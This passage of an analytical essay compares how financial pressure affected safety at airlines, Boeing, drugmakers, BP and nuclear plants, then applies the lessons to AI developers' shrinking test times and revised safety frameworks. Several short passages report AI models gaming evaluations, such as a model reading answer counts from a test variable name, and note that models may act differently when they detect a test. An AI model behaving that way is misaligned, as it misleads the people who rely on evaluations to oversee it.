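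In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios (2013) examined airlines in financial distress separately from those in bankruptcy, using lost luggage and late flights to measure quality. They tried to account for the possibility that bad service had caused the financial trouble. Quality fell when airlines were in distress but recovered somewhat once they entered bankruptcy. Debt overhang could explain this, because US bankruptcy law lets an airline keep flying while it suspends payments on old debts, so more of the benefit from new spending stays with the business. However, lost luggage is a poor stand-in for crash risk because passengers notice it at once.

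Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) reached a different view of what makes airlines take risks after examining 133 US airlines and 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. The risk of an accident was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target, and fell as its results moved away in either direction. According to BYU, an accident was 7% less likely for each 10% deviation from the target.

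Lack of money does not seem to have been the main cause, because the airlines far below target were not the most dangerous. Madsen argues that people take risks, often without realizing it, to reach a goal they have nearly met. He based each airline's target on its own recent performance, so it may not match the target its managers were pursuing. Still, his result fits the earlier example of a developer that skips tests to reach the valuation its investors demand.

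### Deregulation in the United States

Until 1978, the US government controlled airline fares and routes. When Congress ended these controls, many people worried that price competition would force airlines to spend less on safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviewed the evidence. Fares fell, but the accident rate of large airlines was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. The risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

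Competition probably didn't cause the improvement in airline safety after deregulation in 1978. Accident rates had been falling since the 1950s as technology improved, and they stayed close to that trend. But there was little sign of the decline in safety that people had feared. Accidents that began with equipment failure, which should have become more common if airlines had neglected maintenance, fell by 71%. A small study of 42 jet engines found that airlines were waiting longer between workshop visits, yet the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the earlier maintenance spending had apparently done little for safety.

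New airlines had a worse record than established ones in 1979–86, when their passengers faced a 1 in 870,000 risk of death per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million. The figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal accidents, and Savage cites other research that found no noticeable difference for these airlines. The next wave of new airlines, in the early 1990s, did have worse records than established ones. Savage thinks inexperience is a more likely explanation than greed.

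Cheaper fares did not make flying more dangerous, partly because Congress had deregulated prices and routes while the FAA kept its safety rules. Airlines also bear much of the cost of a crash, so, as in Shavell's model, they have a financial reason to take some care. In Savage's version, they would do so even if passengers could not tell safe airlines from unsafe ones.

The costs of a crash include the aircraft, compensation to victims and higher insurance premiums, which give airlines a financial incentive to prevent one. Insurers can strengthen this incentive by charging careless airlines more, so that they pay for the risk before a crash happens. Passengers impose a weaker penalty. In US data from 1960 to 1985, an airline that had a crash lost only about 10–15% of one month's traffic. All these incentives are weaker for an airline close to bankruptcy, because it may not have enough money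 to cover the losses from a crash (the judgment-proof problem).

It is hard to tell from deregulation alone how much regulators and insurers each contributed, because both were present before and after. International evidence suggests regulation matters. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) examined airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and, controlling for their financial health, found better safety where laws were stricter and enforcement stronger. But countries with strict laws differ from others in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much safety a new law would add.

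### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers have faced similar financial pressure. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with new engines that were expected to cut fuel use by about 15%. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace its 737. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which would be quicker and cheaper than developing a new aircraft.

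The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the final report on its investigation of Boeing's 737 MAX in September 2020. It found that Boeing had been determined to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Boeing needed the MAX to handle much like the older 737s to avoid that requirement.

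The new engines made this difficult. They were larger, and Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

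Boeing later extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design. The software could repeat the movement if the false reading continued. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

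US law allowed the FAA to delegate much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. The House committee found that some of these employees knew of safety concerns but did not pass them on to the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure. That year the FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but the officials responsible did not know how powerful the system had become.

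On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators blamed the software's design, the lack of information for pilots, faulty maintenance and the crew's response. The MAX kept flying, even though the FAA estimated in December that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

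Boeing could have afforded a safer design. It made a profit of about $4 billion in 2011, when it launched the MAX, and $10.5 billion in 2018. Between 2013 and early 2019 it spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares. The "tremendous financial pressure" that the House committee described came from competition with Airbus and from Boeing's own targets for cost and schedule. The MAX is therefore good evidence that a rich company can neglect safety to keep up with a rival, but it is little help in predicting what a company will do when it runs short of money.

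### The 2024 door-plug accident

By January 2024, Boeing was losing money. On January 5, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Nobody died, but several people had minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates air accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets, then closed it without the bolts. They also did not record the job, so nobody knew it needed an inspection.

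Factory employees told investigators that they were under pressure to keep up with the schedule and did jobs without enough training. In June 2025, the NTSB concluded that the accident resulted from Boeing's failure to give workers adequate training, guidance and oversight when they removed parts. It also criticized the FAA for ineffective supervision. That September, the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who had delegated authority, to approve a different 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague thought the plane did not meet the required standards.

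Boeing had a clear financial reason to hurry. It lost $2.2 billion in 2023, its fifth annual loss in a row, and airlines pay much of an aircraft's price only on delivery. But the pressure began before the losses. In the summer of 2018, during Boeing's most profitable year, a senior manager at the same factory said exhausted employees were making mistakes and urged his superiors to halt production, but they refused. The two crashes and the grounding also caused much of Boeing's later financial trouble, so poor safety contributed to its losses and may also have resulted from them.

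### How far the evidence applies to AI

The safety of big airlines hardly varied with their profits. Frontier developers are also large companies, but if Rose is right that close regulation helped keep those airlines' safety steady, size alone will not protect a developer that mostly sets its own safety rules. In that respect, it is more like a smaller airline. The work on profit targets suggests watching developers most closely when a launch or funding round would be just enough to reach a goal, even if they have plenty of cash.

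Researchers cannot yet repeat the airline studies with AI companies. IATA's *Safety Report* (2025), from the airlines' main trade association, gives a rate of 1.13 accidents per million flights for 2024. AI has no agreed definition of an accident and no equivalent of a flight to divide by. Frontier developers are also too few, and their histories too short, for researchers to detect an effect as small as 7%. Counting the problems that developers disclose could make careful developers look worse, because they would find and report more of them.

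An accident may also harm an AI developer less than a crash harms an airline. A crash destroys the airline's aircraft and kills its customers, whereas a misused AI model could injure people who have never dealt with the developer and leave the model intact. A developer therefore has less reason than an airline to pay for prevention, unless courts or insurers make it pay for the harm.

An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, while frontier developers largely decide for themselves when a model is ready. The MAX shows the risks of relying on a manufacturer's own staff for certification and of approving a product that later changes. The second risk could also arise in AI evaluation if a developer gave a model new tools or more autonomy after the tests. Aviation also has investigators who can demand records, interview workers and publish what they find. Without them, outsiders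 might have known that a panel came off a 737 but not that its bolts had been left out.

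## What pharmaceuticals and energy show about money and safety

A patient cannot see whether an injection is sterile, and a refinery may run for years on worn equipment before anything goes wrong. Drug and energy companies can therefore cut safety spending for a long time without their customers noticing, and government inspectors are supposed to notice instead. US inspectors watch nuclear plants closely and have watched refineries and foreign drug factories much less closely. Comparing these industries gives some idea of how far inspection can offset pressure to cut costs.

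### Deadlines for approving new drugs

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so every month of review costs the company sales. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Patients got useful drugs sooner because the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

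Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether the deadlines also led to mistakes. They found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The estimates were very uncertain because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

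FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's records did not support the finding. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the errors but replied that their main conclusion still held. The original ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis that again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

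Reviewers may take longer over difficult cases, in which case some of these drugs were riskier from the start. The regulator was also the one in a hurry here, though companies' wish for earlier sales helped create the deadlines. We can learn more from the dispute about fixed dates than about a lack of money. An AI developer that announces a launch date before its testers have finished puts them in a similar position to the FDA's reviewers.

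### How low prices reach the factory

Once a drug's patent expires, other manufacturers can sell copies, called generics. Wosińska and Frank (2023), in *Federal Policies to Address Persistent Generic Drug Shortages*, explain how price competition affects the quality of the injectable generics that hospitals use. Hospitals regard two versions of the same drug as interchangeable and mostly buy the cheaper one. Manufacturers with thin profit margins put off upgrades and run aging production lines around the clock. A line may make 20 to 30 products a year, and workers have to clean it by hand between products, which creates more chances for contamination. Eventually someone finds mold or metal shavings in a product, the manufacturer stops the line, and hospitals run short of the drug.

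Hospitals have little reason to pay more for a reliable supplier, because patients bear most of the harm from shortages. An unpublished FDA analysis estimated that deaths from just one shortage, of the blood-pressure drug norepinephrine in 2011, cost $13.7 billion, or more than $2 million per hospital. All drug shortages together cost the average hospital only about $66,000 a year in extra labor.

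These manufacturers have little money for upgrades and little reason to make them. Even one with plenty of cash would gain little from a better factory if hospitals would not pay more for its products. Wosińska and Frank note that low expected returns have also limited the financing available.

Falling prices seem to make supply less reliable. Yurukoglu, Liebman and Ridley studied a change in what Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid for certain drugs. Shortages then rose more for drugs whose manufacturers' prices had fallen further. Wosińska and Conti argue in *The economics of generic drug shortages* that regulation and the way buyers write contracts prevent generic prices from rising in a shortage and attracting new producers.

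Inspection only partly solves the problem. The FDA approves each factory and inspects it afterwards, but it may hesitate to close one that makes a large share of an essential drug. Wosińska and Frank call such factories "too-important-to-fail". To avoid shortages, the FDA sometimes lets manufacturers depart from its production standards.

### Indian and American generics

Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, compared reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalization, disability and death, in an FDA database. They matched generics made in India with generics made in the United States that had the same active ingredient, form and route into the body. The study covered more than 2,400 drugs sold between 2009 and 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025). The Indian-made drugs had 54%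 more reports of these events after adjustment for sales volume and other factors, according to the Kelley School of Business, where some of the researchers work.

Older generics accounted for the result. Their prices have usually fallen furthest, so their makers have the strongest reason to cut costs. But the researchers inferred this pressure from the age of the drugs without observing any manufacturer's finances, and factories in the two countries differ in other ways.

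The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drugmakers, objected that adverse-event reports cannot prove a drug caused the harm. It also said the database contains duplicates and does not record how many people took each drug, according to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics* (2025). The adjustment for sales partly answers the last point. Dinesh Thakur, a public health activist, replied that manufacturers often assess causation before they submit a report, and that the FDA relies on the same data to decide on recalls. The data justify suspicion of Indian factories in those years, but they cannot show that manufacturing defects caused 54% more harm.

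The alliance also pointed out that the share of Indian inspections with the FDA's worst result fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024. It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because the FDA has usually given foreign factories weeks or months of notice. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) described an FDA trial of unannounced inspections in India. Ball and other researchers compared the results with those of earlier, announced inspections of the same factories. The odds of the worst result were nearly three and a half times as high when inspections were unannounced.

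### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that helped make gasoline. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed into an old drum that vented straight into the air. The liquid shot out of the vent and formed a cloud of vapor, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had allowed close to the unit.

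In its final report in 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot fine anyone, linked the accident at BP's Texas City refinery to years of budget cuts. An internal BP review in 2002 had found that the refinery's maintenance spending fell 41% and its capital spending 84% during the 1990s, and it linked the plant's poor condition to the maintenance cuts. Some of this decline happened under the previous owner, Amoco. After BP and Amoco merged at the end of 1998, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. In late 2004 it set Texas City a target of cutting another 25%.

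The cuts helped turn an operating mistake into a disaster. The instrument that measured the tower's liquid level gave a false reading, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The glass window for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use. Workers had reported some of the faulty equipment before the restart, but managers went ahead without repairing it. One operator was controlling three units from the control room because BP had eliminated a second position in 1999. The refinery had also reduced its central training staff from 28 to eight. In 2002, BP had considered connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapor, but it kept the old vent and saved about $150,000.

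BP's own safety metrics gave little warning because they mostly counted everyday injuries, such as those from falls and vehicle accidents. Precautions against such injuries, like better boots, do not fix corroded pipes. The Baker Panel, a second investigation led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's US refineries. It concluded in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

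The investigators differed somewhat on the role of money. The Chemical Safety Board said that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's senior executives had weakened safety. The Baker Panel found that BP had not always provided enough resources, but said it did not have enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld them to save money.

BP made a profit of more than $15 billion in 2004. The pressure on the people doing the work came from the company's own targets, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. A local manager who has to cut costs by 25% is short of money even if the parent company has plenty.

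The refinery also faced little outside inspection for chemical-accident risks, so BP could neglect it for years before anyone forced the company to stop. Between 1995 and 2005, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, conducted only nine comprehensive planned inspections of these risks nationwide, none of them at refineries.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout

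Five years later, on April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in January 2011 that several decisions by BP and its contractors had saved time and money while adding to the risk. BP used six devices to center the pipe in the well, although its cement contractor had calculated that many more were needed. BP also sent home a crew that could have tested the cement, which later failed to hold back the oil and gas.

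The well was about six weeks behind schedule, and the rig cost BP around $1 million a day including its supporting services. Each shortcut had an immediate, visible benefit, while the added risk was hard to estimate. The commission found that the companies had no adequate system for checking whether time-saving decisions made the well more dangerous, though it did not establish that anyone had knowingly traded safety for money. The responsible federal agency was also poorly placed to check, because it lacked expertise and also collected revenue from offshore drilling.

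### Recalls and injuries at indebted companies

Investigators can usually find a budget cut that preceded a disaster, but plenty of companies cut budgets and have no disaster, so investigations alone can't show whether cuts raise the risk. Studies that compare many companies avoid this problem.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more serious recalls. To reduce the chance that bad products had caused the financial trouble, they examined two outside events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found more recalls among companies that had a lot of debt coming due when the financial crisis began. This evidence is stronger than a simple comparison of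 rich and poor companies, but a recall may reflect either a dangerous product or a company that is unusually careful about reporting problems.

Injuries to a company's own workers are easier to count. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied about 25,000 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. They compared the same workplace in different years while allowing for trends in its industry and state:

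injury rate = debt ÷ assets × b + other company factors + workplace, industry and state effects

When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, a typical difference in the data, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents were driving companies into debt.

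Cohn and Wardlaw then studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others'. They matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared the changes in injuries. To make the results comparable, they estimated the effect of a change in cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Estimated change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| US tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Companies with foreign profits gained cash | −8.7% |
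| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Companies with a lot of debt falling due lost cash | +11.9% |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil companies' non-oil workplaces had more cash available when prices rose | −8.4% |

The actual changes in cash flow were smaller than the one in the table. After the tax holiday, for instance, measured injuries fell by only about 2.4%. The oil comparison rests on 150 workplaces at 19 companies, and the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the financial crisis. Still, all three comparisons link less cash to more injuries, and it is hard to think of one hidden factor that would explain them all. A lack of cash probably causes some injuries, though not a large share.

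Lenders can make safety worse when they step in. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that when a company broke the terms of its loans, lenders' pressure to cut costs led to more injuries. Theorists often expect lenders to discipline managers, but lenders want to be repaid, and others bear most of the cost of injuries.

Safety can also suffer when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues studied US metal mines, whose income rises and falls with world prices, in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022). Higher prices substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules. But when a mine's cash flow rose without making each extra ton more valuable, injuries fell. Having more money for safety helped, but higher metal prices also made it more costly to stop work for safety, and this second effect was larger.

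An AI developer may still face pressure to hurry after its revenue shortfall ends. Strong sales give it more money for testing, but they also mean that each week of testing delays more revenue.

### Why deregulated reactors did not become less safe

Nuclear power is the clearest counterexample. Until the late 1990s, utilities owned US reactors and sold electricity at prices regulators set to cover their costs. Many states then introduced competitive electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent companies. Critics feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

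Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear reactors that were sold, before and after the sale, with those that utilities kept. Because about half stayed under price regulation, she could separate the effect of the sales from industry-wide improvements. She found that safety was no worse at the sold reactors and may have been better. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. But the sold reactors also ran more, which might be expected to cause more dangerous events.

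In a summary of the work for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggested that the new owners took more care because a shutdown cost them more. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. Suppose one produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and sells each for $50, while shutting down would save only $10 in running costs. Each idle day then loses the owner:

24,000 × ($50 − $10) = $960,000

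A 30-day shutdown would cost nearly $29 million, not counting repairs. If $4 million of maintenance reduced the chance of such a shutdown by 20 percentage points, it would save about $5.8 million on average, so the owner would pay for it. A utility that could recover its costs from customers would have less to gain from the maintenance.

This incentive can fail. If the price of electricity fell to $25, the same calculation would put the savings from maintenance at only about $2.2 million, and an owner thinking only of profit would skip it. Hausman warned that her results might not hold for a plant close to permanent closure, which has few future profits to protect. She also could not directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Because of the judgment-proof problem, every owner has too little of its own money at stake to have enough reason to prevent one.

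The incentive also relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order an unsafe plant to shut down. Without that power, an owner could keep a faulty reactor running and earning until it broke. Scrutiny before a plant opens may matter too. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating license reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events. This is consistent with longer reviews improving safety, though they may not have caused the difference.

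In the research, higher earnings from production were associated with better safety at reactors but worse safety at mines, even though both earn more when they keep running. This is probably because neglecting maintenance can lead to a long shutdown at a reactor, while a mine owner can often ignore a hazard and keep digging.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Financial pressure did the most damage where buyers could not see quality, the harm came later or fell on other people, and inspections were weak or easy to prepare for. AI customers cannot check a developer's safety tests, just as patients cannot check whether a production line is sterile. A developer that measures safety by everyday failures could also repeat BP's mistake, because a drop in user complaints is weak evidence about whether a model would help with a rare, severe attack.

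Harm from AI may come quickly or slowly. Criminals could misuse a model within days of its release, which would give its developer early warning of a mistake. But a developer that cuts long-term safety research might not notice the effect until it has trained a much more capable model and cannot reliably control it. Cutting that research is more like deferring maintenance at a refinery, except that BP's engineers knew how to fix the worn equipment, while AI researchers do not yet know how to solve some of the problems they are studying.

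Inspections of AI are weaker than inspections of nuclear plants because AI developers choose how much access to give outsiders. A model can also behave differently when it detects a test, so even an unannounced inspection may not show how it normally acts. If many businesses came to depend on one model, a regulator might be as reluctant to take it offline as the FDA is to close a factory that makes an essential drug.

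The financial incentive that helped at reactors could also exist for AI. At OpenAI's 2025 cost of serving users, each dollar of lost sales would leave it at least 43 cents worse off, and more if it still had to pay for the idle computing. But this gives developers a reason to be careful only if unsafe models come off the market. A developer that can keep selling a model after a serious problem comes to light is more like the mine owner, because it loses revenue mainly when it stops to test.

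## Shorter testing and weaker safety commitments

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which decides how long to test its own models, had cut testing from months to days. OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten their safety frameworks to give more weight to what rivals do, and critics think both companies loosened their rules.

### How testing before release works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model has "High" capability if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. The framework concerns only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

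Every new frontier model first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". In one biology test, the model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. In cybersecurity tests, it tries to break into software. Testers often use a version that rarely refuses requests, because attackers may find a way around refusals. A score above a preset mark suggests that the model may have reached High or Critical capability.

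Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can ask for "deep dives", in which experts try to misuse the model, researchers run laboratory studies, or outside organizations do their own tests. If the model has High capability, then before releasing it OpenAI must also show that its safeguards work. The committee then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's top leaders can accept or reject.

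The times below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the testing of a model released that September. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

| Part of testing | Time |
|---|---|
| Astra tries to improve a small AI model | 5 hours per attempt |
| Astra looks for unknown flaws in an operating system and exploits one | Up to 12 hours |
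| Astra does the same with a web browser | 29 hours, then 12 more for the official version |
| Automated search for jailbreaks (one part of it) | 200,000 chip-hours, or about 8 days on 1,000 chips |
| Outside experts review an Anthropic risk report | 30 days |

More chips can speed up the automated work. With 10,000 chips, the jailbreak search would take 20 hours. But people still have to design the tests, read the results, fix the problems and test again, and more chips don't shorten laboratory experiments.

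A developer can avoid waiting for a slow study by assuming the worst result. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but noted that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

### What a week of delay costs

A developer that delays a new model can keep selling its old ones, so it loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought:

cost of a week's delay = weekly sales × increase from the new model × share left after serving users

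OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion comes to about $960 million a week. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, and OpenAI keeps 43 cents of each extra dollar, as its 2025 costs imply, a week's delay would cost it about $41 million. An extra month of testing would cost about $180 million, or 0.4% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

Anthropic is growing faster and may lose more sales if it delays a release. Its revenue was about $5.4 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, or roughly $420 million more per week. If new models caused all of that growth, each week of delay in releasing them would have cost up to $420 million in sales.

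The indirect costs could be much larger. Customers may switch to a rival during the delay and stay there, and investors may lower their expectations. Hof (2026), in *AI safety and financing worries multiply*, wrote that slower growth could cut the valuation in Anthropic's planned share sale from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. That $500 billion difference is more than a thousand times the weekly sales figure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, described similar pressure on both companies to keep releasing better models to justify their valuations. Lost sales alone are therefore a weak reason to skip a month of testing, but losing investors' confidence would be a much stronger one.

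### From months to days at OpenAI

Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and other groups had recently had only days to assess new models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They also said OpenAI was putting less time and money into reducing the risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless".

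OpenAI published its revised framework four days after the report, and a spokesperson pointed to it when asked about testing times. OpenAI said there that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that "work well for a faster cadence of model deployment". The framework requires automated tests for every covered model but sets no minimum testing time.

The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. GPT-4 was a large advance on earlier models, and OpenAI had less experience with testing then. The "days" may also refer to how long each group had with a nearly finished model, and OpenAI may have run its own tests for longer. Still, some of the testers thought they had too little time, and they were in a good position to judge.

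OpenAI is right that automated tests can do more in less time. Before releasing Astra, it simulated the model's behavior on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees' own work, far more than people could check by hand. But automated tests can also go wrong in ways that take people time to notice:

- In one cybersecurity test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It remembered a different published flaw and used that instead, so its score partly reflected memory.
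- In a protein test, early versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a variable in the test software.
- OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can clear a model without a deep dive if the model's automated test scores stay below preset thresholds. A faulty automated test could therefore lead OpenAI to skip the slower deep dive that would have exposed the fault.

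In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Although the longer interval loosened a rule, it may well have improved the testing.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its original framework from 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. The April 2025 revision replaced that rating with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.

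OpenAI may make the adjustment only if it does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI justified the clause by arguing that a rival's unsafe release would increase the danger whatever OpenAI did, so strict safeguards on its own models would achieve less.

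These conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If a rival's safeguards stopped half of all attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 60% and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself would judge how much danger this added. It might add little if attackers could already get equally good help elsewhere, but it could add a lot if OpenAI's model were more capable or easier to obtain.

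Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to make a special announcement when this baseline changes an ordinary release decision.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the same revision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI replied that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other policies, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". But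 the revision also tightened other rules by making AI self-improvement a separate category and requiring a report on the safeguards for dangerous models.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause for Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes adding stronger safeguards and does not cite a rival's release as a reason to weaken any.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy would require the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the wording PC Gamer quoted, if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. In 2024 Anthropic still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

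Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include producing strong evidence that a model will not enable a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It would still delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

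- Anthropic has a significant lead over every competitor and has not yet shown that it can contain the risk of catastrophe.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

Either way, Anthropic needs good evidence about its competitors. A single careless or secretive rival could release it from the second promise.

Anthropic's stated reason was that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

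Anthropic (2026) also said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now promises a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it relies heavily on rivals' behavior to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped trusting safety commitments from any AI company.

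Whether a lone pause is pointless depends on how rivals respond. It reduces the total danger if:

risk avoided by pausing > extra risk from rivals because of the pause

Suppose Anthropic's next model would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models would add six. A pause by Anthropic would reduce the total risk as long as the rivals' contribution stayed below seven points. Their contribution might rise if they gained Anthropic's customers and researchers, or if nobody else developed good safety methods. It might fall if they felt less pressure to hurry. Anthropic did not estimate either effect in the policy and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

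The length of the pause also matters. In 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and still launched what it called the world's most intelligent model. A company can evidently delay briefly without losing its lead. But Anthropic's old commitment had no time limit, and researchers might take years to solve some safety problems. Anthropic's argument is much stronger against a pause of years than against a few more weeks of testing.

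Anthropic blamed competition for the change and did not say that it needed money. The two motives are hard to separate because a developer that falls behind its rivals also loses sales. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

### Testing of the 2026 models

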